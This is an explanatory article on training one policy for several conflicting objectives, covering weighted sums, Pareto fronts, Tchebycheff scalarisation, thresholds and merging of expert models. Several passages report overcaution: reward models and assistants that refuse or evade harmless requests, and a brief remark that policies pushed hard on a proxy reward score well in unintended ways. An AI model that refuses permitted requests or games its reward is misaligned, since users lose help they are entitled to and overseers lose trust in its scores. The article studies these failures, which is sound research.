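# Balancing many conflicting objectives in trained policies: scalarisation, Pareto fronts and policy merging

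## Training one policy on several objectives

Multi-objective training fits one policy to several goals at once, where progress on one goal may hinder progress on another. A policy is a trained rule that maps an input to an output or an action. A thermostat that learns when to switch on the heater has a policy, and so does a chatbot, which maps a question to a reply. An objective is a quantity that training is meant to increase. A criterion is something people care about in the policy's behaviour, whether or not anyone knows how to measure it.

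The ideas are older than language models. Economists call an allocation Pareto-efficient when nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, and operations researchers built methods on the same notion for problems such as designing a car that is both cheap and comfortable. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) traces this work through multi-objective reinforcement learning, which has papers from 1982 onwards, to language-model training, where researchers began using the methods around 2023.

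### Fine-tuning by reward

A language model learns from a huge body of text to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). After this training alone, it may well continue a question with more questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the three steps that turn it into an assistant. Developers first train it on instructions paired with good replies. Next, they collect comparisons in which a person picks the better of two replies to the same prompt, and they train a second network, the reward model, to score the preferred reply higher. Finally, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters (the numbers inside the network) to make high-scoring replies more likely.

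The score is only a stand-in for what people want, and a policy pushed hard enough towards a stand-in will come to score well in ways that nobody intended. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a fixed earlier model, usually the one from which this last step starts. That model is the reference policy. Training then maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y a reply, r the reward, π the policy in training and π_ref the reference policy. The KL divergence measures how differently the two policies spread probability over possible replies, and it is zero when they are identical. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point; a small one leaves it freer to chase reward. Lambert derives the exact solution: the best policy gives each reply a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose one reply scores a point more than another.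 With β = 1, training multiplies the odds in its favour by about 2.7, and with β = 0.1 by about 22,000. In neither case can the ideal policy write something to which the reference policy gave no probability at all.

### Why the objectives conflict

Suppose a policy is trained on two rewards, one for helpfulness (doing what the user asked) and one for harmlessness (not assisting or causing harm). *Constitutional AI* (2022) gives the simplest case of conflict between them, an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" and so is harmless but completely useless. Real training runs have come close to this. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes policies that gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, and attributes this to optimising too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

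The conflict is already present in the reward models. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained some reward models on helpfulness comparisons only, some on harmlessness comparisons only, and some on both. They then tested how often each kind preferred the better of two replies. On the part of the XSTest benchmark where a refusal is right, the harmlessness-only models chose correctly 98.7% of the time. On the part where a proper answer is right, they chose correctly only 5.8% of the time. Guessing would score about 50%, so these models were systematically preferring the wrong reply. On the hard portion of AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instruction-following tasks, the helpfulness-only models scored 95.6% and the harmlessness-only models 15.9%.

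Training on both kinds of comparison did not combine the strengths of training on each alone. The mixed models still scored 94.2% on AlpacaEval, but they scored only 21.4% on an adversarial test in which the worse reply looks helpful on the surface, compared with 74.3% for the harmlessness-only models. The models were all small (versions of GPT-2 and SmolLM2) and trained on one dataset, so the results are better evidence that the objectives conflict than of how much they conflict in a current assistant.

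Some of the trouble comes from how people collect comparisons. In the 2022 assistant project, crowdworkers building the harmlessness data picked the more harmful of two replies, so the models never learned, past the first turn of a conversation, what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request looks like. The same crowdworkers rewarded evasion. A reply that declines and explains why could do tolerably on both objectives if raters gave it credit, and *Constitutional AI* aimed for such replies. *Safe RLHF* (2023) instead had people judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, on the view that a single mixed training objective is unreliable when the two conflict so often.

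### Dominance, fronts and weights

With K objectives, each reply y to a prompt x has a reward vector of K scores, which *Meta-Aligner* (2026) writes as r(x, y) = [r₁(x, y), …, r_K(x, y)]. A policy's score vector is the average of these reward vectors over many prompts and the policy's replies to them. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of score vectors of all policies that no available policy dominates.

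Take four imaginary policies, each with a score from 0 to 10 on two objectives:

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 10 |
| D | 3 | 3 |

Dominance filtering discards every candidate that another candidate dominates. B dominates D because B scores 4 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while D scores 3 on both. Nothing dominates B, because A is less harmless and C is less helpful. Nothing dominates A or C either, because A is the most helpful of the four and C is the most harmless. Filtering therefore removes D and keeps A, B and C, but it doesn't help in choosing among those three.

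B dominates D, but A and C do not, so D would be on the front if nobody had trained B. A front depends on which policies are being compared. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that nobody knows the true front in real applications, since better data or a better algorithm might push it outwards. They therefore compare the fronts that different methods reach under the same training procedure.

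Choosing one policy, or training one with an algorithm that maximises a single number, requires turning the vector into a number. That step is scalarisation. Its commonest form is the weighted sum: give each objective a weight of zero or more, let the weights add up to 1, multiply each reward by its weight and add. With 0.75 on helpfulness and 0.25 on harmlessness, A scores 7.5, B 4, D 3 and C 2.5. (B wins under no weights whatever, although it is on the front.) The penalty for leaving the reference policy carries over unchanged. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, subtract it once from the weighted total, so that training for the weights w maximises

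J_w(π) = w₁E[r₁] + … + w_K E[r_K] − f(π)

where f(π) is the penalty, commonly β times the KL divergence. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) lists other scalarisations in use, among them weights that change during training and the Tchebycheff form, which attends to the worst-served objective instead of the total.

The effect of a weight depends on the scale of the reward it multiplies. If helpfulness is scored out of 100 instead of 10, A gets 100 and B gets 40. B still dominates D, but equal weights now give A 50 points and C 5, whereas before they gave each 5. Developers can also weight objectives implicitly through their choice of training prompts. The 2022 assistant project made its over-cautious policies less cautious partly by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

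The word "weights" can confuse readers of this literature. Machine-learning papers commonly use it for the numbers inside a network. Rame and colleagues interpolate these numbers, but their paper also discusses weightings of rewards. Here, "weights" means the importance of objectives, and "parameters" means the numbers inside the network.

### Three families of method

The most direct method is to train a policy on a fixed weighted sum of the objectives and retrain for every other choice of weights. Lee and colleagues needed eleven runs to cover two objectives, with weights from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1. The same spacing gives 66 combinations for three objectives and 1,001 for five. Rame and colleagues consider a coarser grid risky because a minor change of preference can change the solution substantially. Kim and colleagues are more hopeful, because a policy trained for one set of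 weights is often nearly the best for neighbouring sets. They prove that a finite portfolio of policies can come within a chosen tolerance of the best weighted score for every possible choice of weights. Their upper bound on the portfolio's size still grows steeply with the number of objectives, because that number minus one is an exponent in the bound.

A developer can train one expert policy per objective and combine the experts afterwards to get intermediate trade-offs, so the number of training runs depends on the number of objectives rather than the number of weightings. One method is parameter averaging, which Rame and colleagues call a rewarded soup. It takes a weighted average of the experts' parameters and produces a single network that needs no more compute to run than one expert. Another method, output mixing, combines the experts' next-token probabilities during generation, which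 means running every expert for every token. Averaging requires experts with the same architecture and starting model, while mixing requires only a shared vocabulary. In a variant called Bone Soups, each expert trains on a mixture of objectives that favours one of them. Rame and colleagues prefer to combine policies after training for a political reason as well as a financial one. They object that when engineers fix the trade-off before training, users can neither see that decision nor revisit it.

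A steerable policy is one trained model that takes the desired weights as an input. In the version that Lee and colleagues propose, the prompt opens with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". The percentages vary across training examples, and the reward for each reply is the sum of the objectives' rewards, weighted by the stated percentages. They asked the trained policy which animals a person can hunt for fun, using three different weightings. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks, elk and bear. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and added advice about local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it apologised and declined to answer. Choosing which weights to train on is difficult. Training mostly on balanced weights worked well for harmlessness against helpfulness but made the Pareto front collapse for humour against helpfulness,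 so their method keeps shifting training towards the weights on which the policy currently performs worst.

Training fewer models usually takes less computing, though not in strict proportion. On one task with a model of 7 billion parameters, Lee and colleagues report 102 GPU hours for the eleven retraining runs, 18.5 for training two experts and averaging their parameters, and 9 for their own steerable policy. Rewards-in-Context, an earlier method that also produces a single model, took 20 GPU hours.

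### Three promises

The case for any of these methods depends on three claims. First, users can reach every point on the Pareto front by choosing suitable weights. Second, no available policy dominates the one they receive. Third, the weights produce the trade-off the user intended, so someone who cares three times as much about helpfulness as about harmlessness gets the balance they had in mind.

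A method can fail in one way without failing in another. If it can produce only A and C, it never returns a dominated policy, but it cannot reach B. If it returns D when B is available, users get a worse policy than they need to accept. If someone sets equal weights hoping for an even-handed policy and gets A, no policy dominates the result, but it is not the balance they intended.

Rame and colleagues adopt the working hypothesis that averaging the experts' parameters in all possible proportions produces a policy for every point on the Pareto front and no policy that another dominates. From this they derive a lemma that if a user wants to maximise a weighted sum of the rewards, some average of the experts is the best policy for that user. The proportions in that average may differ from the user's weights. Setting them equal worked in an image-captioning experiment, and a developer can otherwise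 search for good proportions on spare data. The lemma does not cover users whose preferences cannot be expressed as a weighted sum of those rewards. Kim and colleagues argue that even if a developer retrains from scratch for the exact weights requested, a user who asks for 0.75 on helpfulness and 0.25 on harmlessness may get a policy that behaves differently from what they intended, and may be unable to tell until they see it at work.

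## What is proved about weighted sums and their alternatives

### Positive weights and zero weights

If every weight is positive, no available policy dominates one that maximises the weighted sum. To prove this, write R₁(π), …, R_K(π) for the average scores of a policy π on K objectives, and suppose π has the largest weighted sum of all available policies. If another available policy π′ dominated π, it would score at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. Because every weight is positive, its weighted sum would be larger than π's, which contradicts the choice of π.

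The argument works for any collection of policies, whether it is four rows in a table or every possible setting of a network's parameters. It requires π to have the largest sum in the collection, so it does not apply when training ends at a policy that is good but does not have the largest sum.

The proof fails if a weight is zero, because a higher score on that objective no longer makes the total larger. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one action scores 0.8 and 0.2 on two objectives and another scores 0.8 and 0.7. With all the weight on the first objective, the actions tie, and an algorithm may return the first action even though the second dominates it. Even a tiny weight on the second objective breaks the tie in favour of the better action. With a zero weight, there is still a weaker guarantee that no policy is better than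 the chosen one on every objective, since such a policy would have a larger sum.

Fine-tuning maximises the weighted rewards minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy, so it can favour a policy that another dominates on the rewards alone. Suppose one policy earns 6 on both rewards with a penalty of 1, and another earns 7 on both with a penalty of 3. Training favours the first, by 5 to 4. The theorem still holds if the penalty is subtracted from every reward, which is how *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) defines the objectives of a fine-tuned policy. Because the weights add up to 1, this gives the same total as subtracting the penalty once after weighting. The guarantee then covers the penalised scores, here (5, 5) against (4, 4), so a policy further from the reference may still do better on every reward.

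### Policies that no weights select

The converse, that every undominated policy has the largest weighted sum for some choice of weights, is false. Policy B from the table of four imaginary policies is a counterexample. Let w be the weight on helpfulness. Then A, which scores (10, 0), has a sum of 10w, and C, which scores (0, 10), has a sum of 10(1 − w). These sums add up to 10, so the larger is always at least 5. B scores (4, 4), so its sum is 4 for every w and is never the largest.

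Trying more weights does not help, and B would still lose if it improved modestly to (4.9, 4.9). On a graph of the two scores, maximising a weighted sum means sliding a straight line outwards until it is about to leave the set of policies. The line touches A or C last, because B sits in a dent between them. *Small Towers Make Big Differences* (2020) states the general limitation that linear weighting finds only solutions in the convex region of a front, where there are no dents. Qiu and colleagues prove that weighted sums can miss undominated policies in this way when every policy is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same situation.

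### Randomising between policies

Suppose a developer can also toss a coin before each reply and use A on heads and C on tails. This mixture scores (5, 5) on average, which dominates B. B is therefore no longer on the Pareto front, and nothing is lost if maximising a weighted sum never selects it.

The same trick works for any two policies. Using π with probability λ and π′ otherwise gives average scores of λR(π) + (1 − λ)R(π′), and as λ runs from 0 to 1 these fill the straight line between the two score vectors. A set that contains the whole line between any two of its points is convex, so randomising makes the attainable set convex. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, constructs a single policy with the same averages, so the developer doesn't need to choose between the two at random. At each step, the single policy combines the two policies' probabilities for the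 next action, giving more weight to whichever policy was more likely to have produced the history.

The converse holds when the set of attainable score vectors is convex. The score vectors that would beat a given policy on every objective also form a convex set. If no attainable policy beats the given policy on every objective at once, these two sets do not overlap. Two convex sets that do not overlap can always be separated by a flat boundary (a line for two objectives, a plane for three), and the direction perpendicular to that boundary gives the weights. The given policy maximises the weighted sum with those weights.

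Some of those weights may be zero. If the front is a quarter circle, for example, the endpoint (1, 0) is optimal only when the second objective has zero weight. Grand-Clément proves that positive weights are enough when the attainable set is a polytope, a flat-sided shape with finitely many corners.

Ties are a more practical difficulty. Once mixtures are available, the front in the example is the straight line from A to C. With equal weights, every point on that line has a weighted sum of 5, and with any other weights, either A or C wins. The mixture (5, 5) can therefore win only in a tie with infinitely many other points, and no choice of weights singles it out. Qiu and colleagues show the same problem on a front running from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.2), and conclude that weighted sums give users poor control on a flat front even when every point on it maximises some weighted sum.

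Jiang and colleagues show that, under regularity conditions, a penalty for moving away from the reference policy gives each choice of weights exactly one best policy, so there are no ties. A zero weight can then no longer produce a dominated policy, as long as policies are compared on their penalised scores.

### How many policies a mixture needs

In a Markov decision process, the standard model of acting in steps, the policy chooses an action at each step, and the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Grand-Clément proves that with finitely many states and actions, and the same transition probabilities for every objective, the attainable set is a polytope and each corner is attained by a deterministic policy. This is because a policy's score on each objective depends linearly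 on how often it takes each action in each state, and the possible frequencies form a polytope. Maximising a weighted sum is then an ordinary problem with one reward, w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K.

Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove a corresponding result for processes that run indefinitely, such as a sensor that balances the accuracy of its reports against the energy used to send them. They show that policies at neighbouring corners of the polytope choose different actions in only one state, so a policy on the edge between them needs to randomise only there. They also show that, with K objectives, every point on the front is a weighted average of at most K corners, because it lies on a flat face of at most K − 1 dimensions. For five objectives, a mixture of five deterministic policies is therefore always enough.

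The bound holds for weighted sums and for any other scalarisation under which improving one objective, with the rest unchanged, always improves the combined score. Luo and Pappas assume finitely many states and actions, and that under every fixed policy the process ends up circulating within one group of states, wherever it started. Finding the right K policies can still be hard, because even ten states with three actions each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 deterministic policies.

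Objectives can have different transition probabilities, for instance because two groups of users respond differently to the same reply. Grand-Clément shows that the attainable set is then still convex, but that reaching some points on the front may require a policy whose actions depend on the path to the current state. Maximising the equally weighted sum of even two such objectives is NP-hard, so there is probably no algorithm that is fast in every case.

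### What the average conceals

The mixture's score of (5, 5) is an average that no single reply gets. Half of its replies are as helpful as possible but score 0 on harmlessness, and the other half are harmless but useless. Suppose that B's replies all score close to (4, 4), and that a reply is only as good as the lower of its two scores. Then each of B's replies is worth about 4, and each of the mixture's is worth 0. The mixture dominates B only if people care about the average of each objective over many replies. Averaging may be reasonable for energy use, but it is a strange way to judge whether individual users got an acceptable answer.

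Grand-Clément raises the related objection that a randomised policy in healthcare could give different treatments to two patients in the same condition. The designer would then have to explain to practitioners why a random number generator was making part of the decision.

The theorems also assume that every possible policy is available, but a network of fixed size can represent only some of them. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) analyses linear networks in which several prediction tasks share one layer. If the layer is at least as wide as the number of tasks, the network can fit all of them as well as possible at once, so the front is a single point and optimising any weighted sum leads to it. If the layer is narrower, the tasks have to share limited capacity. The attainable errors then form a union of several surfaces, and weighted sums can reach the whole front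 only under further conditions.

*Small Towers Make Big Differences* argues that multi-task models with ample capacity have a convex Pareto front, which gives some justification for weighted sums. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) notes that in convex problems no algorithm can outperform a well-chosen weighted sum trained to convergence. The paper treats whether real networks reach their Pareto front under standard training as an empirical question.

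All of this work concerns prediction tasks, so it is an imperfect guide to fine-tuned language models. A large network can do several prediction tasks well because each can have its own output, but a chatbot gives one reply to a prompt. If helpfulness and harmlessness favour opposite replies, extra capacity won't remove the conflict. Imperfect training causes further losses, and can even leave an objective below its starting value.

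### Other ways to choose

Tchebycheff scalarisation starts from an ideal point z, which combines the best attainable score on each objective taken alone. (Qiu and colleagues add a tiny margin to each score.) The chosen policy is the one whose worst weighted shortfall from that point is smallest:

minimise over π: max_i w_i (z_i − R_i(π))

In the example, the ideal point is (10, 10), which no policy attains. With equal weights, the worst weighted shortfall is 5 for A and C, 3.5 for D and 3 for B, so B is the best choice. It remains the best choice for any weight on helpfulness between 0.375 and 0.625. Qiu and colleagues prove that Tchebycheff scalarisation with positive weights can reach every undominated policy, even when the attainable set is not convex.

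Users also get better control over mixtures than with a weighted sum. If A and C can be mixed at random, a weight of w on helpfulness selects the mixture that uses A with probability w. A user who sets this weight to 0.75 gets average scores of (7.5, 2.5), whereas a weighted sum would select A every time.

A drawback is that a dominated policy can now win even when all weights are positive. A policy E scoring (4, 6) would dominate B, but with equal weights both would have a worst weighted shortfall of 3, because both fall 6 points short on helpfulness. Grand-Clément analyses the related rule of maximising the lowest score, which has the same defect, and shows that breaking ties by the largest total removes it.

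Tchebycheff scalarisation is also harder to optimise. The maximum has kinks where the worst objective changes, and Luo and Pappas note that standard dynamic programming fails for nonlinear scalarisations because the total no longer splits into rewards for individual steps. Qiu and colleagues avoid the kinks by training one auxiliary policy per objective alongside the main policy, to estimate the ideal point. They prove that the number of samples needed for an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as many samples. Their algorithms cover finite problems with randomised policies, and Qiu and colleagues leave open how to handle deterministic policies efficiently.

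A developer can instead set thresholds on the secondary objectives and maximise the main one:

maximise R₁(π) subject to R_j(π) ≥ c_j for j = 2, …, K

If harmlessness must be at least 4, only B and C qualify, and B is chosen because it is more helpful. Thresholds can select any undominated policy, even without convexity. If each threshold is set to that policy's own score, any policy that met the thresholds with a higher main score would dominate it, so no such policy exists. As with Tchebycheff scalarisation, ties can allow a dominated policy to be selected. For example, B and E both pass the threshold with a helpfulness of 4.

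The developer has to know roughly which scores are attainable, since a threshold of 11 on harmlessness would exclude every policy. Exceeding the threshold also gets no extra credit. A more serious problem is that a threshold on average scores does not protect individual users if the developer randomises between policies. Using A 60% of the time and C 40% gives average scores of (6, 4), which meets the threshold and beats B on helpfulness, yet 60% of replies score 0 on harmlessness.

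In a polytope, thresholds and weights are closely connected. Grand-Clément's proof that positive weights reach the whole front requires every objective to stay at least as high as a given undominated policy's score, then derives a weight from each requirement's Lagrange multiplier. In the example, gaining one point of harmlessness means losing one point of helpfulness, so the weights are equal. Every mixture of A and C ties under equal weights, however, so the weights alone do not single out (6, 4), as the threshold does.

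Lexicographic order ranks the objectives by importance. The developer finds all the policies that maximise R₁, keeps those among them that maximise R₂, and continues down the list. Policy A wins if helpfulness is ranked first, and C wins if harmlessness is. No policy dominates the winner, because a dominating policy would score higher on the first objective where the two differed. But the smallest gain on a higher-ranked objective outweighs any loss on a lower-ranked one, so a policy scoring (10.1, 0) would beat one scoring (10, 9). If the scores come from noisy reward models, exact ties will be rare, and the lower-ranked objectives will almost never affect the choice.

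A weighted sum can reproduce this order if the weights differ enough. When every score is a whole number from 0 to 10, each objective needs 11 times the weight of the next. For five objectives, the largest weight is 11⁴ = 14,641 times the smallest.

| Rule | Winner among A, B, C and D | Winner if A and C can be mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | A or C (tie) | Any mixture of A and C (tie) |
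| Weighted sum, 0.75 on helpfulness | A | A |
| Tchebycheff, equal weights | B | (5, 5) |
| Tchebycheff, 0.75 on helpfulness | A | (7.5, 2.5) |
| Most helpful with harmlessness at least 4 | B | (6, 4) |
| Lexicographic, helpfulness first | A | A |

### Dependence on units

In the earlier example, rescoring helpfulness out of 100 changed the result of equal weights. Even doubling the helpfulness scores breaks the tie between A and C in A's favour, because equal weights on the doubled scale are equivalent to weights of 2/3 on helpfulness and 1/3 on the other objective on the old scale. Doubling doesn't change which policies dominate others, because it preserves their order on each objective.

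Tchebycheff scalarisation has the same weakness. After the doubling, A's worst weighted shortfall is still 5 but B's rises from 3 to 6, so A replaces B as the winner under equal weights. Lexicographic order is unaffected because it never compares amounts of different objectives. Thresholds are also unaffected if the developer converts them to the new units.

The units of a learned reward are often unclear. A standard reward model treats the probability that a person prefers one reply to another as the logistic function of the difference between the two replies' rewards. If 90% of raters prefer the more harmless of two replies, the model fits a reward difference of about 2.2. If 60% prefer the more helpful one, the difference is about 0.4. With equal weights, harmlessness would then count more than five times as much as helpfulness for this pair, only because the raters agreed about it more.

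### Objectives learned from comparisons

The problem is worse if people never judge the objectives separately. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) models a person who compares two records of behaviour and gives a single verdict. The person can prefer either record, call them equally good, or call them incomparable because each is better in some respect. In the model, clear preferences depend on the total difference across the objectives, and verdicts of "incomparable" depend on how much the differences vary between objectives, multiplied by the person's sensitivity to conflict.

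Large conflicts with low sensitivity produce exactly the same verdicts as small conflicts with high sensitivity. The developer can therefore learn the sum of the objectives from the comparisons, but not the scale of the conflict between them, however much data they collect. Suppose there are two objectives and the conflict in the learned rewards is half its true size. A user who asks for weights of 0.75 and 0.25 gets a policy that is optimal for 0.625 and 0.375. Even a user who puts all the weight on one objective gets the policy for 0.75 and 0.25, so the ends of the true front may be out of reach. The developer also can't tell from the comparisons which learned objective is which.

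The policy that is best under equal weights is always correct, because the sum is known. The other remaining guarantees depend on the number of objectives. With two objectives, any positive weights on the learned rewards give a policy that is undominated on the true ones, and if the scale is right, the learned rewards recover every policy that weighted sums could have found. With three, the learned objectives can be a rotated version of the true ones, and infinitely many rotations fit the data equally well. Policies for weights close to equal are still undominated. For more extreme weights, Drago and colleagues prove only an approximate guarantee, which at its weakest allows another policy to be better on all three objectives by up to a quarter of the widest range that any objective spans.

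The paper describes its guarantees as vacuous above three objectives. Formally, weights within 1/√(K(K − 1)) of equal weights remain safe for any number of objectives K, but this safe region shrinks quickly. Its radius is 0.41 for three objectives and 0.22 for five, while putting all the weight on one of five objectives means moving 0.89 from equal weights. With more than three objectives, the model of the person also no longer ensures that, when one option is better on every count, someone is more likely to state a clear preference than to answer "incomparable".

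Developers can avoid the rotation problem by collecting separate judgements for each objective, as *Safe RLHF* did. They would still have to decide how many points of one reward are worth a point of another.

### Why evenly spaced weights give uneven trade-offs

A developer who wants a range of policies will usually train on evenly spaced weights, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The resulting policies can still be very unevenly spaced. Suppose a policy can give only reply A or reply C, the reference policy gives each half the time, and the penalty coefficient β is 1. The best policy for a weight of w on helpfulness then gives reply A with probability 1/(1 + e^(10 − 20w)), by the exact solution for penalised training. Weights of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 produce average helpfulness scores of about 0.2, 1.2, 5, 8.8 and 9.8. Eight of the eleven policies are within 0.2 points of an extreme.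 To get averages of 2.5 and 7.5, the developer would need weights of about 0.445 and 0.555, which are not among the eleven.

A stronger penalty spreads the policies out but shortens the front. With β = 10, the averages change gradually with w, but only between 2.7 and 7.3.

Jiang and colleagues explain the effect through the speed at which the score vector moves along the front as the weight changes. For a one-step problem like this, they derive the formula

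v(w) = (1/β) · √(w² + (1 − w)²) · Var(r₁ − r₂)

where the variance is that of the difference between the two rewards when the best policy for w chooses the reply. The variance is large while the policy divides its probability between replies on which the rewards disagree, and it almost vanishes once one reply has nearly all the probability. In the example, the score vector moves almost 600 times as fast at w = 0.5 as at w = 0.9.

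Adding up the speed from 0 to w gives the distance travelled along the front. Jiang and colleagues' method, SURF, chooses weights that divide the total distance into equal parts. Since the distance is usually unknown in advance, the algorithm starts with evenly spaced weights and partly trains a policy for each. It then measures the gaps between the policies' scores, shifts the weights to even out the gaps, and continues training. For two objectives, and under assumptions that include a suitably convex problem, Jiang and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated distances falls to a floor proportional to 1/N², where N is the number of gaps.

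SURF was tested on small control problems and one language model. In Deep Sea Treasure, where an agent trades the value of treasure against travel time, the widest gap between neighbouring policies was 17 times the narrowest with evenly spaced weights and 1.45 times with SURF. Averaging experts' parameters lowered the ratio to 1.04 on the same task, but the more even spacing was of little use because the averaged policies fell short of the Pareto front.

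The language-model experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, to summarise Reddit posts, with separate rewards for quality and faithfulness to the facts. SURF reduced the ratio from 5.9 to 2.9 for the same amount of training. That figure is unreliable because its standard deviation across evaluation batches was 5.4. A more stable measure, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, fell from 0.65 to 0.30. Hypervolume, here a measure of the area that the policies' scores cover (larger is better), rose from 3.76 to 4.03.

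SURF measures distance in reward units, so doubling one reward would change which policies count as evenly spaced. A user choosing from the menu may also notice a large difference between two policies with similar scores, or no difference between two with very different scores.

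## What is proved about combining separately trained policies

A combination of separately trained experts may not be as good as a policy trained directly on the weighted sum of the objectives. The argument that parameter averaging matches direct training rests on two hypotheses, which researchers have proved only for simple reward functions. The theorem for output mixing is exact, but it applies to the probabilities of whole replies, and a language model has too many possible replies to compute them all.

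### Two hypotheses about averaged parameters

Let θ₁, …, θ_N be the parameters of N experts, one per objective. An average uses each expert in some proportion λ_i, where these merging coefficients are zero or more and add up to 1. They need not equal the weights w_i that a user puts on the objectives. Rame and colleagues first suppose that, for every objective k and every choice of coefficients,

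R_k(Σ λ_i θ_i) ≥ Σ λ_i R_k(θ_i)

The left side is the score of the averaged network, and the right side is the average of the experts' scores. Under the hypothesis, if the helpfulness expert scores 10 on helpfulness and the harmlessness expert scores 2, an equal average of their parameters should score at least 6. Tossing a coin before each reply to choose which expert answers would also score 6 on average, so the hypothesis is that averaging the parameters does at least as well as the coin on every objective. Researchers call this property linear mode connectivity.

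The second hypothesis is that the averages cover the Pareto front. The lemma that each user with a weighted-sum preference has a best policy among the averages depends on it. This hypothesis does not follow from the first. Suppose two experts score (10, 0) and (0, 10), their equal average scores (6, 6), and direct training could produce a policy scoring (8, 8). The average beats choosing between the experts by coin toss, which scores (5, 5) in expectation, but it is well short of the front because the (8, 8) policy is better on both objectives.

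Rame and colleagues support both hypotheses mainly by experiment, and acknowledge that linear mode connectivity lacks a full theoretical guarantee.

### Why the experts need a shared starting model

Averaging the parameters of two good networks is not guaranteed to produce a good network. Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with all their connections, changes the order of its parameters but not the function it computes. Two networks trained from scratch may therefore have learned similar features in different orders, in which case averaging them blends unrelated units. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that models from different bases need their neurons aligned before merging.

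Experts that start from the same pretrained model begin with their units in the same order. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual explanation that averaging them works because they tend to stay in one basin of the loss, with no region of poor performance on the straight line between their weights.

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme failure of weight averaging. A transformer's attention layer multiplies two matrices together, so reversing the sign of both leaves the product unchanged. If one expert has the original matrices and another has the reversed ones, the two behave identically, but averaging their weights equally sets both matrices to zero. Fine-tuning from a shared start is unlikely to reverse the signs, but the example shows that testing experts separately cannot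 reveal whether averaging them will work.

Rame and colleagues also prove that averaging the parameters of two experts gives nearly the same outputs as averaging their outputs, with an error that grows as the square of the distance between the experts. For example, in a toy network with one parameter θ and output θ², averaging experts at θ = 1 and θ = 1.2 gives a network that outputs 1.21, while the average of their outputs is 1.22. Experts at 1 and 3 are ten times as far apart, and the corresponding outputs are 4 and 5, so the error is a hundred times as large.

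### Quadratic rewards

Close to its maximum, a smooth reward looks like an upside-down bowl. Rame and colleagues therefore analyse rewards of the form

R_i(θ) = R_i(θ_i) − η_i ‖θ − θ_i‖²

where expert i sits exactly at the top of its own bowl and η_i measures how steeply the reward falls in every direction. The first hypothesis then holds automatically, because the height of such a bowl at an average point is never below the average of the heights.

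Setting the derivative of the weighted sum to zero gives the best parameters:

θ* = Σ w_i η_i θ_i / Σ w_i η_i

This is an average of the experts, with coefficients proportional to w_i η_i. The result holds for any number of experts and also implies the second hypothesis. It also shows why the user's weights can be the wrong merging coefficients. Suppose there is one parameter, the experts are at 0 and 1, and the second reward is four times as steep as the first (η₁ = 1, η₂ = 4). With equal weights on the objectives, the best coefficients are 0.2 and 0.8. They leave the weighted reward 0.4 below its value if both objectives could be at their maximum, compared with 0.625 below for equal coefficients.

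*Bone Soups* (2025) trains experts on mixed objectives to reduce this kind of error. If the two experts in the example train on 75/25 and 25/75 mixtures of the objectives, they end up at about 0.57 and 0.92. Their equal average is 0.75, close to the optimum of 0.8, and leaves the reward only 0.407 below the maximum. However, the results are worse at the ends of the range. For a user who cares only about the first objective, the merging formula in *Merge and Guide* (2025) gives coefficients of 1.5 and −0.5 and a parameter of about 0.40. An expert trained on that objective alone would reach the optimum of 0.

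The harder case is a reward that is steeper for some parameters than for others. Consider a network with two parameters and experts at (0, 0) and (1, 1), each scoring 1 on its own objective and 0 on the other. The first objective is ten times as sensitive to the first parameter as the second objective is, and the reverse holds for the second parameter. A sensible policy takes each parameter mostly from the expert whose objective is more sensitive to it. With equal weights, the optimum is (1/11, 10/11), which scores about 0.92 on both objectives. Averaging uses the same proportions for both parameters, so it can reach only points on the diagonal between the experts. The midpoint scores 0.75 on both objectives, so the optimum dominates it.

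Rame and colleagues bound the loss from this restriction for two objectives. Let M be the largest ratio, over all parameters, between the two rewards' steepness. If each expert scores Δ less than the other expert on the other's objective, and w is the weight on one of the objectives, the best average falls short of the optimum by at most

Δ · w²(1 − w)²(M − 1)² / (w(1 − w)(M − 1)² + M)

For equal weights, the bound simplifies to (Δ/4) · ((M − 1)/(M + 1))². Averaging loses nothing when M is 1, at most 0.03Δ when M is 2, and at most 0.17Δ when M is 10. The loss never exceeds Δ/4. The two-parameter example exactly reaches the bound for M = 10.

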